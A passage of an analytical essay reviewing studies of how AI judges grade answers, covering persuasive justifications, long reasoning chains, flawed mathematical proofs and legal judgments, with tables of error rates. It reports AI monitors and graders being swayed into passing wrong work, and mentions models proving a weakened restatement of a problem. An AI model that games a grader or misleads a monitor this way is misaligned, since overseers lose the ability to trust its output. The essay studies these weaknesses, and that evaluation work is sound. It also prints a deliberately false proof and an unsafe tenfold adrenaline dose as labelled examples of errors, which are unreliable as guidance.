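Luna seems to have used the explanations. With a plain justification, its CRR rose from 28.1% to 38.5% and its IRR fell from 22.6% to 16.7%. No other judge improved on both measures. Luna's discriminability rose by 0.50, but the empty explanation also raised it by 0.29, and there is no obvious reason why text without content should help. The rise in CRR amounts to ten verdicts. On the everyday scenes, plain justifications lowered Luna's CRR from 75.0% to 70.8% and Pro's only from 92.5% to 90.8%, so Pro's resistance looks more dependable.

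A judge could answer most of the questions correctly and still be swayed by a justification. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% correctly, the most of any judge, compared with 47.2% for Luna. Its CRR still fell from 40.6% to 33.0% when a plain justification was added.

Cai and colleagues tested this more directly with 70 easy questions and deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly, and they rejected 83.7% of the wrong answers when no explanation was attached. Persuasive explanations lowered that rate to about 77%. The average drop was about half as large as on the main set, so knowledge probably helps. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by about six points, nearly as much as on the main set, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only cause.

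*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* gives an example in which a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park in a picture. The wrong answer gives a name and adds that it is inscribed on a bench, while the right answer says that the picture does not show the name. The judge prefers the wrong answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the name cannot be determined.

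These results may understate what the proprietary judges can do, because Cai and colleagues ran them at their lowest reasoning settings and newer versions exist. Asking six of the open judges to reason before giving a verdict made only a modest difference. With the four verdicts converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14.1 points without reasoning and 11.5 with it.

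JUPE normally presents the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When the researchers merged them into one response, as in most real answers, the rise for the same six judges was larger, at 22.7 points.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write much longer explanations, in which they propose an answer, doubt it and check it again. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge short answers with and without the chain of reasoning that led to them. The judges had no reference answer and replied "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The pass rate is the share of answers that they called certain. If an answer did not pass, the judge did not necessarily think it was wrong.

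The main results are for Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, of which only 23.2% were correct. When Qwen3-8B judged answers without the reasoning, its pass rate was 57.8%, and with the reasoning it was 88.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%. The published figures also allow separate rates for wrong and right answers, which the table gives for six of the judges, without and then with the reasoning:

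| Judge | Pass rate | Wrong answers passed | Right answers not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama3-70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 32.2% → 63.6% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

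In one published example, a chain of reasoning misleads because every step after the first follows naturally from the one before. The question is who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The chain starts with the wrong album for the song, continues with a consistent story about a fan with a connection to the band, and ends with the wrong name.

Tu and colleagues conclude that weak judges are swayed by reasoning, while strong ones, the last three in the table, can sometimes use it to find errors. Claude's verdicts were correct 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it. But its discriminability, calculated from the same figures, fell from 1.9 to 1.6 with the reasoning, and its criterion rose from −0.37 to 0.64. Claude became stricter with both right and wrong answers, which improves accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. Discriminability did not rise for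 GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 either.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) suggests that a longer record of steps may give an AI overseer more claims to doubt, so it rejects more sound work without necessarily getting better at finding errors.

On easy school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right, accepting answers more readily improved accuracy. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also raised the number of wrong answers the model accepted from 12 to 26 out of 30.

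Claude's large fall in pass rate is unusual, even for Claude. Its pass rate fell only from 14.0% without the reasoning to 10.4% with it when the answers came from Qwen3-14B, and from 11.8% to 8.8% when they came from Qwen3-32B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the published table gives Claude pass rates of 73.0% and 85.0%. These are the figures for Llama3-8B, apparently copied into the wrong row. The other figures in Claude's row imply that its pass rate fell from about 30% to about 5%.

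Judges did not show the same scepticism towards reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than the small Qwen one. DeepSeek answered 46.4% of the factual questions correctly. Claude accepted 12% of its wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 17% to 87%. Both judges also became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with Claude's discriminability falling from 2.6 to 0.4.

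This is a more serious failure than the average result in JUPE, where the judges' threshold for accepting answers shifted but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not change. It probably happened because Claude could check most of the bare answers from memory but relied on the reasoning chain when it had one. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains misled the judges by looking plausible and well structured, but did not measure either quality. For developers who grade answers from strong models, these figures matter more than the reassuring ones for Claude in the table.

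### Coherence and truth

Tu and colleagues also tried to separate two properties of a chain, its fluency and its factual accuracy. To disrupt fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To reduce accuracy, they then made such statements false, changing 365 days to 100, for example. The insertions went either at the start of the chain or at the end. These are the pass rates on a set of factual questions where 44.8% of the answers were right:

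| Judge | No reasoning | Intact reasoning | True insertions at start | False insertions at start | True insertions at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 53.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 71.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% | 39.2% |
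| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Four irrelevant sentences at the start cancelled the whole benefit that Qwen3-8B's answers got from their reasoning. The same sentences had much less effect on most judges when placed at the end, perhaps because the argument was already complete. Nothing tested had much effect on Llama3-8B.

Making the sentences false usually lowered the pass rate further, but more errors did not always lower it more. GPT-4o passed 13.4% of the answers when one statement was false, 7.8% when three were, and 23.4% in the version with the most errors.

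"Fluency" is a slightly misleading name for what changed, since each inserted sentence reads well but the insertions damaged coherence, the way each step leads to the next. The false statements were unrelated to the question, so the experiment does not test whether judges notice a false step that the answer depends on, like the 5 ml in the adrenaline explanation. That kind of error matters more in a specialist answer, and it is probably harder to spot because it doesn't interrupt the argument.

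DeepSeek-V3.1's results also show that a judge can be too sensitive to incoherence. It approved 1.0% of the answers when true but irrelevant sentences preceded them, so it must have withheld approval from nearly all of the correct ones.

### Whether a judge should read the explanation

One could object that it isn't a fault for a judge to change its verdict after reading an explanation. Teachers give marks for working, and a sound argument is evidence that its conclusion is true.

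In principle, an explanation can help a judge assess an answer. Tu and colleagues accept that correct reasoning often goes with a correct answer, although they add that a right answer can come with flawed reasoning. An explanation can even help an attentive judge spot a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the question is when Toyota first came to the United States. The explanation gives 1958 but mentions that some sources might say 1957, which is correct.

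But if judges used explanations in this way, they should reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. An explanation for a wrong answer has to contain a false description or a bad inference, which gives the judge another chance to catch the mistake. Of the 14 judges in JUPE, only Luna improved on both counts. Adding a plain justification raised discriminability by an average of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.26). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but it would come with a much clearer rise in accepted errors.

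How much an explanation can help depends on the judge's own knowledge. A judge with the information that an adult needs 0.5 ml can catch the adrenaline error at the second step. Without this information, the judge can confirm only that 5 times 1 is 5, and should be no surer of the dose than before. Tu and colleagues argue more generally that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking an answer, so a judge that cannot check the answer is unlikely to be able to check the reasoning.

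The purpose of the grading also matters. A hospital might reasonably want to fail a correct dose that came with nonsensical reasoning, because a clinician could apply the same reasoning to the next patient. A judge used for this purpose needs to give separate verdicts on the dose and the reasoning. When Cai and colleagues told five judges to consider the explanation's quality as well as correctness, but still asked for a single verdict, plain justifications lowered the CRR by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the usual instructions.

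Even a judge explicitly told to check reasoning may not do so. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gave AI monitors step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions, along with an answer that the prompt certified as correct. It kept the reasoning fixed and changed only whether the certified answer matched the solution's conclusion. When the certified answer matched a wrong conclusion, the rate at which monitors flagged an error fell by 66 percentage points. When it contradicted a correct conclusion, the rate rose by 58 points. The direction of each change was the same for all seven monitors.

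## Wrong mathematical proofs that read well

A mathematical problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so right and wrong attempts usually end with the same sentence, and a judge has to follow the argument to tell them apart. Later steps also depend on earlier ones, so one false step on the first page can invalidate several pages of correct algebra after it.

A correct numerical answer can follow from an invalid argument. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) checked the proofs behind models' answers to recent competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered accuracy by about 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for OpenAI's o3. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

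### A proof with one false step

In one invented example, the task is to prove that if n is a whole number and 12 divides n², then 6 divides n.

> Suppose that 12 divides n² = n × n. By Euclid's lemma, a number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Both factors are n, so 12 divides n, and n = 12k for some whole number k. Therefore n = 6 × 2k, so 6 divides n.

The statement is true, and the proof cites a real theorem, Euclid's lemma. But the lemma covers only prime divisors, and 12 is not prime. If n is 6, for example, 12 divides n², which is 36, but not n. Everything after the proof's second sentence depends on this mistake, so the proof fails even though its last line is correct. A sound proof would apply the lemma to 2 and 3 separately. Both are primes that divide n², so both divide n, and therefore 6 does too.

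An AI judge might accept a faulty proof because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error, because it grades leniently, or because it defers to a theorem the proof cites by name. Deference is the explanation only if the judge would reject the same step without the theorem's name. The main studies of proof grading compare judges' scores with experts' scores, which shows how often wrong proofs pass but not why.

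### University mathematics

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at upper-undergraduate to early-graduate level, in ten fields from differential equations to graph theory. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some PhD-level coursework, graded more than 1,300 proofs from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, the score for a correct proof with a small oversight. A proof with a small but genuine mistake scored 0.75.

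The researchers considered using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. They decided against it partly because a model can translate a problem into a weaker or different statement and prove that instead, and an expert would have to spot the mismatch.

Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. They had no reference solution, but they had a rubric for each problem, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and experts revised. The two published rubrics list the key steps of a correct argument, so these judges had more help than a judge without any reference. They had to give a score before explaining it.

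Each judge used two rubrics in turn. One was the rubric that the experts used, which allows standard graduate-level theorems. The other penalises advanced theorems used without derivation. The table shows the results with this stricter rubric. The last two columns come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the published rates:

| Judge | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs failed | Discriminability, d' | Criterion, c |
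|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 1.63 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 1.37 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 1.54 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 1.65 | −0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 1.63 | −0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 1.29 | −0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.24 | −1.21 |

Even the strictest judges passed about a third of the proofs that experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed nearly three-quarters, mainly because its threshold for passing a proof is so low. It distinguishes correct proofs from wrong ones only slightly less well than DeepSeek-V3, but its threshold is far lower. The choice of rubric made little difference. With the experts' rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the wrong proofs and Llama passed 74.8%.

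Average scores make the gap look smaller. With the experts' rubric, the experts' average was 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen and 0.901 for Llama. Overall pass rates can do the same. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, closest to the experts' 67.7%, but only because it passed 39.6% of the wrong proofs and failed 12.3% of the right ones, and these errors partly cancelled out.

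Some of the "wrong" proofs have only minor flaws, since a score of 0.75 counts as a fail. For one algebra problem, an expert called GPT-5 Pro's proof the best of the five but gave it 0.75, partly because it cited no reference for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable. A judge that gave this proof 0.9 would count as having passed a wrong proof. The rates in the table therefore mix serious errors with disagreements about how much a proof should spell out. Leading models have become much better at mathematics since this experiment, so current judges probably pass fewer wrong proofs.

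The gap between the judges' and experts' scores varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 0.15 below the experts, perhaps because the judges deducted points for skipped routine steps in standard integrals and the experts did not. The proofs in combinatorics were also much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed 27.3% of the problems in combinatorics and 100% in differential equations. A judge that gives nearly every proof a high score will overrate proofs most in the fields where they are weakest, regardless of their style.

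### Errors that judges noticed

A judge can also find the false step and still score the proof generously. One problem asks for a proof that a network breaks into small pieces when most of its points disappear at random. A proof by o3-deep-research relied on a false formula for counting connected groups of points. The expert identified this as the main step and gave the proof 0.25. GPT-5.2 Pro also explained why the formula was false, but gave the proof 0.5 once and 0.75 another time.

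GPT-5.2 Pro even gave credit to submissions without a proof. When a model failed to respond, the submission consisted of the problem and an error message. Experts gave these submissions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, citing the correct restatement of the problem. It also gave 0.25 to a sound proof of an unrelated theorem.

Gonzalez and colleagues see this as part of a "Sycophancy Trap", in which judges reward mathematical text that looks authoritative even though its logic is broken. That seems a poor description of a judge that gives marks to an error message, which contains no argument. Leniency is the simpler explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 0 to one of the empty submissions that GPT-5.2 Pro had given 0.25, so not every judge does this. None of these scores was high enough to pass, but they raise a model's average.

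### Proofs of false statements

Some of the problems asked for proofs of statements that turned out to be false. One was about polynomials in two variables, such as x² + y. It asked for a proof that treating a polynomial p as zero gives an integral domain (a system in which two nonzero elements never multiply to zero) exactly when p is irreducible, meaning that it has no proper factors. An expert gave 0 to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof, which treated the false statement as true. Six of the seven judges gave it 0.9.

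This is less serious than it sounds, because the statement, as the judges' comments restate it, fails only when p is 0. Taking the quotient by 0 leaves the ring unchanged, so the result is an integral domain, but mathematicians do not call 0 irreducible. Several judges noted that the proofs had skipped such special cases, but they treated this as a minor gap, as many lecturers would.

However, the judges missed a real error in the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 falsely claimed that the polynomials form a principal ideal domain, a more restrictive kind of system. The expert called this the major mistake, but none of the six judges mentioned it in their published comments. The standard argument needs only a weaker property, which the polynomials do have and which the proof also stated. The error may therefore be easy to repair, but a judge should still catch a confident false claim like this.

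A problem about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network, gives clearer evidence. The task was to prove that such a tree is unique exactly when two properties hold, which is false in one direction. One solution refuted the statement and claimed that the second property alone was equivalent to uniqueness. DeepSeek-V3 gave it 0.75, deducting marks because it did not prove the original statement. DeepSeek-V3 described the claim about the second property as mathematically accurate, but an expert who found the same claim in GPT-5 Pro's proof called it wrong and gave that proof 0.25. DeepSeek-V3's score was therefore probably too high, although Gonzalez and colleagues present it as a case of a judge punishing a correct insight.

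In a third case, the task was to build a symmetric Venn diagram from any number of identical convex polygons, although a theorem rules this out for six or more. Llama gave one attempt 0.9 and praised its "rigorous construction". Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.5 even though its output stated that such a diagram could not exist. The human scores are not a firm standard here either, since they ranged from 0 to 0.75 and the expert who gave 0.75 also wrote that the solution was wrong.

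### Olympiad proofs with a marking scheme

Graders do much better when they know what a correct proof contains. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs by three models for 145 problems from mathematics competitions. Experts with competition experience scored them from 0 to 7. The researchers then tested six models as graders, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists how many points each step is worth. The table shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the experts', in points:

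| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six graders were too generous when they had neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. The marking scheme reduced this much more than the reference solution did, and the reference solution alone barely helped DeepSeek-R1. A reference solution shows one valid approach, but a grader still has to decide how much credit to give an incomplete attempt at a different one.

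The best grader, ProofGrader, is o3 given both documents. It grades each proof five times and takes the median score, which differs from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so it was not biased towards acceptance overall.

Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' score by two points or more. One pattern they found was "overtrust in sophisticated but incorrect frameworks". In a typical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument that assigned heights to parts of the problem, but never checked that certain paths do not cross, which the proof requires. ProofGrader rewarded the overall structure and technical vocabulary. In another case, DeepSeek-R1's whole argument depended on the false claim that an expression is never negative. ProofGrader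 treated the claim as true but unjustified. A grader that made this mistake with the Euclid example would ask for more detail about why 12 divides n.

Some of the proofs that ProofGrader scored too low were correct but untidy. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, started again and reached a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt. In another proof, a single mislabelled point led ProofGrader to treat many later steps as unjustified. So the near-equal rates of over- and under-crediting don't show that presentation is harmless. A grader that relied on presentation could give neat but wrong proofs too much credit and messy but correct ones too little, and the two errors would cancel in the average.

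ProofGrader's results were more reassuring in a test of selection. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and graders chose the best. ProofGrader's choices improved as the pool grew, even though a larger pool would give an easily misled grader more chances to pick a persuasive but wrong proof. From pools of 16, it chose proofs that experts scored at 4.14 on average, close to the 4.62 for perfect choices. When o3 graded proofs only as correct or incorrect, its choices averaged 2.48.

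### Graders that nearly match experts

Google DeepMind reports even closer agreement with experts. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a grader for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 public models had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

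These correlations show that the grader ranks models well, which is often what a developer needs. They are weaker evidence that it grades single proofs correctly, because a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1, and averaging over 30 problems removes most random errors. Averaging would not remove a strong preference for one model's style, so the results are some evidence against a large bias of that kind when the grader has a reference.

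Luong and colleagues also had models sort 1,000 individual proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without a reference or guidelines. The categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the successful grader, was right 44.3% of the time, and the best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Some of the errors were small, such as calling a correct proof almost correct. The researchers found that even the grader with a reference sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down unconventional but correct solutions, and they recommend using it alongside human checking.

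The best result without a reference comes from the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues' collection of 5,062 proofs written by language models. Former olympiad contestants and people who had reached the last stages of national selection marked each proof correct or incorrect. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human ones on 89.3% of a set of 292 proofs, or 90.8% when five of its verdicts were combined by voting. Two humans who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

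The human figure measures agreement between two people who can both be wrong. If each errs independently at rate p, then 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. GPT-5 is also scored against labels that are wrong about 5% of the time. If it is right with probability q, its expected agreement is 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), so 89.3% agreement implies that q is about 94%. GPT-5 would then be almost as accurate as one human grader. But this calculation assumes that humans and models make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same subtle errors, the true error rates are higher.

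Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below that, at 61.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.6 points above it, at 70.6%.

A reference solution hardly helped in this test. It changed GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0%, raised o3's by 2.8 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.7 points. This need not contradict the results of Ma and colleagues. A judge can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but to give partial credit it must work out how far the proof has got, and a marking scheme helps most with that.

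Differences in the mathematics and the grading standards probably explain much of the contrast with QEDBench. About 84% of the problems in the Open Proof Corpus are at high-school level, and the instructions for human graders defined acceptable omissions to prevent overly strict marking. QEDBench used more advanced material, and a proof could fail for stating a standard fact without support.

### Whether polish causes the high scores

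High scores for wrong proofs are well documented, but the evidence that polish causes them is much weaker. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, in each proof. Scores rose slightly with density for Qwen 2.5 Max (correlation 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not for GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores.

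GPT-5.2 Pro's scores followed the experts' most closely, so they should have risen with formula density if better proofs simply had denser formulas. They did not, which makes that explanation less likely and makes it more plausible that appearance affected the two most lenient judges. But the proofs also differed in length, author and subject, and nobody rewrote the same proof with fewer symbols to see whether its score fell.

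A judge may also accept a wrong proof because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, even with a reference and a marking scheme, while its scores for o3's proofs were almost exactly right. In the Open Proof Corpus, it judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly and 91.6% of o3's. It may score its own style higher, or it may miss the same false steps when grading that it missed when writing. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism between models of the same family after adjusting for the experts' scores, with a largest effect of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

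The scores o3 gave without a reference or marking scheme also fit the explanation that it lacked the knowledge to judge the proofs. It gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many, but it gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than when it had both documents. A grader that could not tell weak proofs from strong ones would give both middling scores, whereas polish should not have lowered the scores of strong proofs. On problems that o3 could not solve itself, its scores were too high by 1.4 points on average.

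The most suggestive evidence comes from the 20 proofs whose scores changed most, by four points or more, when o3 received the two documents. The score for one of them, a proof for a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates, fell from 7 to 1. o3 had called this proof essentially correct before it had the documents, but with them it found that a central inequality fails for some values. Ma and colleagues judged that 80% of the 20 proofs combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental errors, but they give no such figure for the other proofs. All the proofs came from strong models that write fluently, so the ones o3 graded correctly may look just as sophisticated.

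In direct tests on simpler mathematics, a claim of expert approval barely changed most judges' scores, and elaborate formatting rarely led recent judges to choose a wrong solution.

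## Wrong legal and medical answers that read well

A judge can find the error in a proof by following the argument closely enough. Legal and medical answers depend more on facts outside the text, so a judge can follow every sentence and still miss an error.

In law, an answer can cite a real statute that does not support its claim. Under one paragraph of Article 107 of Poland's Public Procurement Law, a public buyer should ask a bidder for missing documents, while another paragraph rules out adding documents later. An answer that applies the second paragraph to a case governed by the first reaches the wrong result, even if it describes the article accurately. Checking that the article exists would not reveal the mistake.

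In medicine, a plan can be sound apart from one unsafe item. "Lay the patient flat, call for help, inject 5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh and observe for several hours" is nearly all correct, but the dose is ten times the usual one. A judge that averages its marks over the steps would score this plan highly. Partial credit is reasonable in a school exam but not here, because the patient would receive the unsafe dose along with the correct steps.

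### A Polish legal examination

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and have 120 minutes to write a judgment that gives a ruling and the reasons for it. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and must make no fundamental errors. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings.

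The official examining committee graded the three judgments, and GPT-4o graded them separately. GPT-4o had a lot of help. Its prompt contained the marking criteria and a twelve-point answer key, and told it to be as critical as a senior court judge. In each cell, the committee's points come first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
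| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

All three judgments failed by a wide margin, yet GPT-4o scored each of them 85 or higher. Its scores were also close together. It put Bielik only three points behind GPT-4.1, while the committee put Bielik 29 points behind.

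For both GPT-4.1 and Claude, the committee's language scores nearly match GPT-4o's. Most of the gap between the two graders' totals comes from the law and facts criteria, which account for 50 of the 51 points for GPT-4.1 and 47 of the 60 for Claude. The fourth criterion is harder to compare because the committee graded the logic of the reasons, while GPT-4o was instructed to assess the precision and enforceability of the ruling.

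The committee marked legal provisions very strictly, giving Claude no points for them although it found Claude's ruling largely correct. This strictness cannot explain the whole gap. Full marks for legal provisions would have raised the three judgments' totals to 67, 60 and 38, still 21 to 47 points below GPT-4o's.

In its written comments, GPT-4o missed errors it could have found by checking the answer key. According to the key, a single member could hear this case, but all three judgments named a panel of three. The key also specified who should pay the costs and how much, and the committee criticised how all three judgments handled costs. GPT-4o mentioned neither problem. It described the legal provisions Claude cited as "correctly referenced", although the committee found that some of those articles do not exist.

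GPT-4o once noticed that Bielik had relied on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, which was central to the case, but called this a "minor discrepancy" and still gave Bielik 28 of 30 points for legal provisions. GPT-5.2 Pro similarly found the false formula in a proof but still gave the proof at least half marks.

Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee. On closer reading, it found the reasoning inaccurate, inconsistent and often without a basis in law. One comment on GPT-4.1's judgment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This might suggest that GPT-4o assessed the judgments only on how they first appeared.

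That explanation doesn't fit Bielik's score well. The committee found Bielik's text too terse to understand and lacking in legal terminology, so good style can hardly have earned it 85 points. GPT-4o also described parts of it as wordy. General leniency explains all three scores more simply. Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style and length. Claude's judgment, the longest at over 3,500 words, did score highest, but only two points above GPT-4.1's.

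The study is also very small, with three texts and one judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o. Karp and colleagues report no GPT-4o score for a judgment that deserved to pass, so it is unclear whether it would have scored a good judgment any higher than these.

The committee also knew that AI had written the texts. The researchers had planned a blind comparison, but the exam questions had to stay confidential until the recruitment results were out. Committee members said that knowing this did not affect their marks, because the texts were so much worse than the human candidates' texts. That fits poorly with their remark about first impressions, unless the remark was mainly about GPT-4.1's judgment.

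*AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, reports closer agreement between an AI judge and lawyers. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases, and the rank correlation between their scores and the AI judge's was 0.45 for consistency with the facts, 0.63 for application of the law, 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. These figures are some evidence that an AI judge can tell better legal writing from worse.

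The correlations that *AppellateGen* reports, like those for olympiad proofs, do not show whether the judge's scores are too high. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o's ranking of the three texts had a correlation of 0.5 with the committee's, which is within *AppellateGen*'s range, even though GPT-4o scored every failed judgment far above the pass mark.

### Real statutes that do not support the claim

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a narrower task and got much better results. Fifteen models answered legal questions from memory, and GPT-5.4 graded their answers to 350 of the questions. It broke each expert-written reference answer into separate ideas, then recorded which ideas each model's answer covered or contradicted. It also classified every numbered statute or ruling that an answer cited.

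GPT-5.4 classified 53.2% of 5,140 citations as correct, 45.2% as citing real sources that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as citing non-existent sources. Checking only whether a source exists would therefore have caught about one bad citation in 30.

A legal expert and two students then checked 323 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts or knowing which models had written the answers. The students verified each citation. For answers that cited a source, the judge and the legal team agreed 91% of the time on whether the answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the judge had accepted an answer in which the team found a bad citation.

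The share of bad citations that the judge missed depends on how many answers had one. If half did, the 9% of cases with a disagreement would be 18% of the answers with a bad citation. If more than half did, the share would be smaller. Either way, the judge caught most of them, but a lawyer who relied on its approval would still file some bad citations.

Overall, this judge was too strict. It gave the answers an average of 2.32 on a five-point scale of legal adequacy, while the legal team gave them 2.85. It rated 8.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the team.

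GPT-5.4 may have done so much better than GPT-4o in Poland for several reasons. It is a newer model, the answers were much shorter, and it checked citations separately instead of giving one score for all the law in a long document. It may also have known the law better. It graded 90.3% of the citations in its own answers as correct, the highest rate of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues did not run an older judge on the same answers, so their results don't show which of these reasons mattered.

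GPT-4o can be strict on other legal material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), it graded answers to questions about statutes against official answers. It agreed with human evaluators in 88.3% of cases, and most of its mistakes were rejections of correct answers. When the official answer was short, it tended to mark down answers that gave more specific details. The wrong answers it accepted were often generic ones that failed to name an essential body, such as the Ministry of National Defense. GPT-4o's leniency in Poland therefore probably had as much to do with the task as with the model.

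The Colombian data also show that a judge without a reference would gain little by trusting answers for being on topic. Across 11,055 answers, the correlation between how directly an answer addressed the question and how correct it was, both rated by AI judges, was only 0.08. Length was slightly more informative, with a correlation of 0.21, partly because the correctness measure gives more credit to answers with more correct content.

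### Clinical errors inserted on purpose

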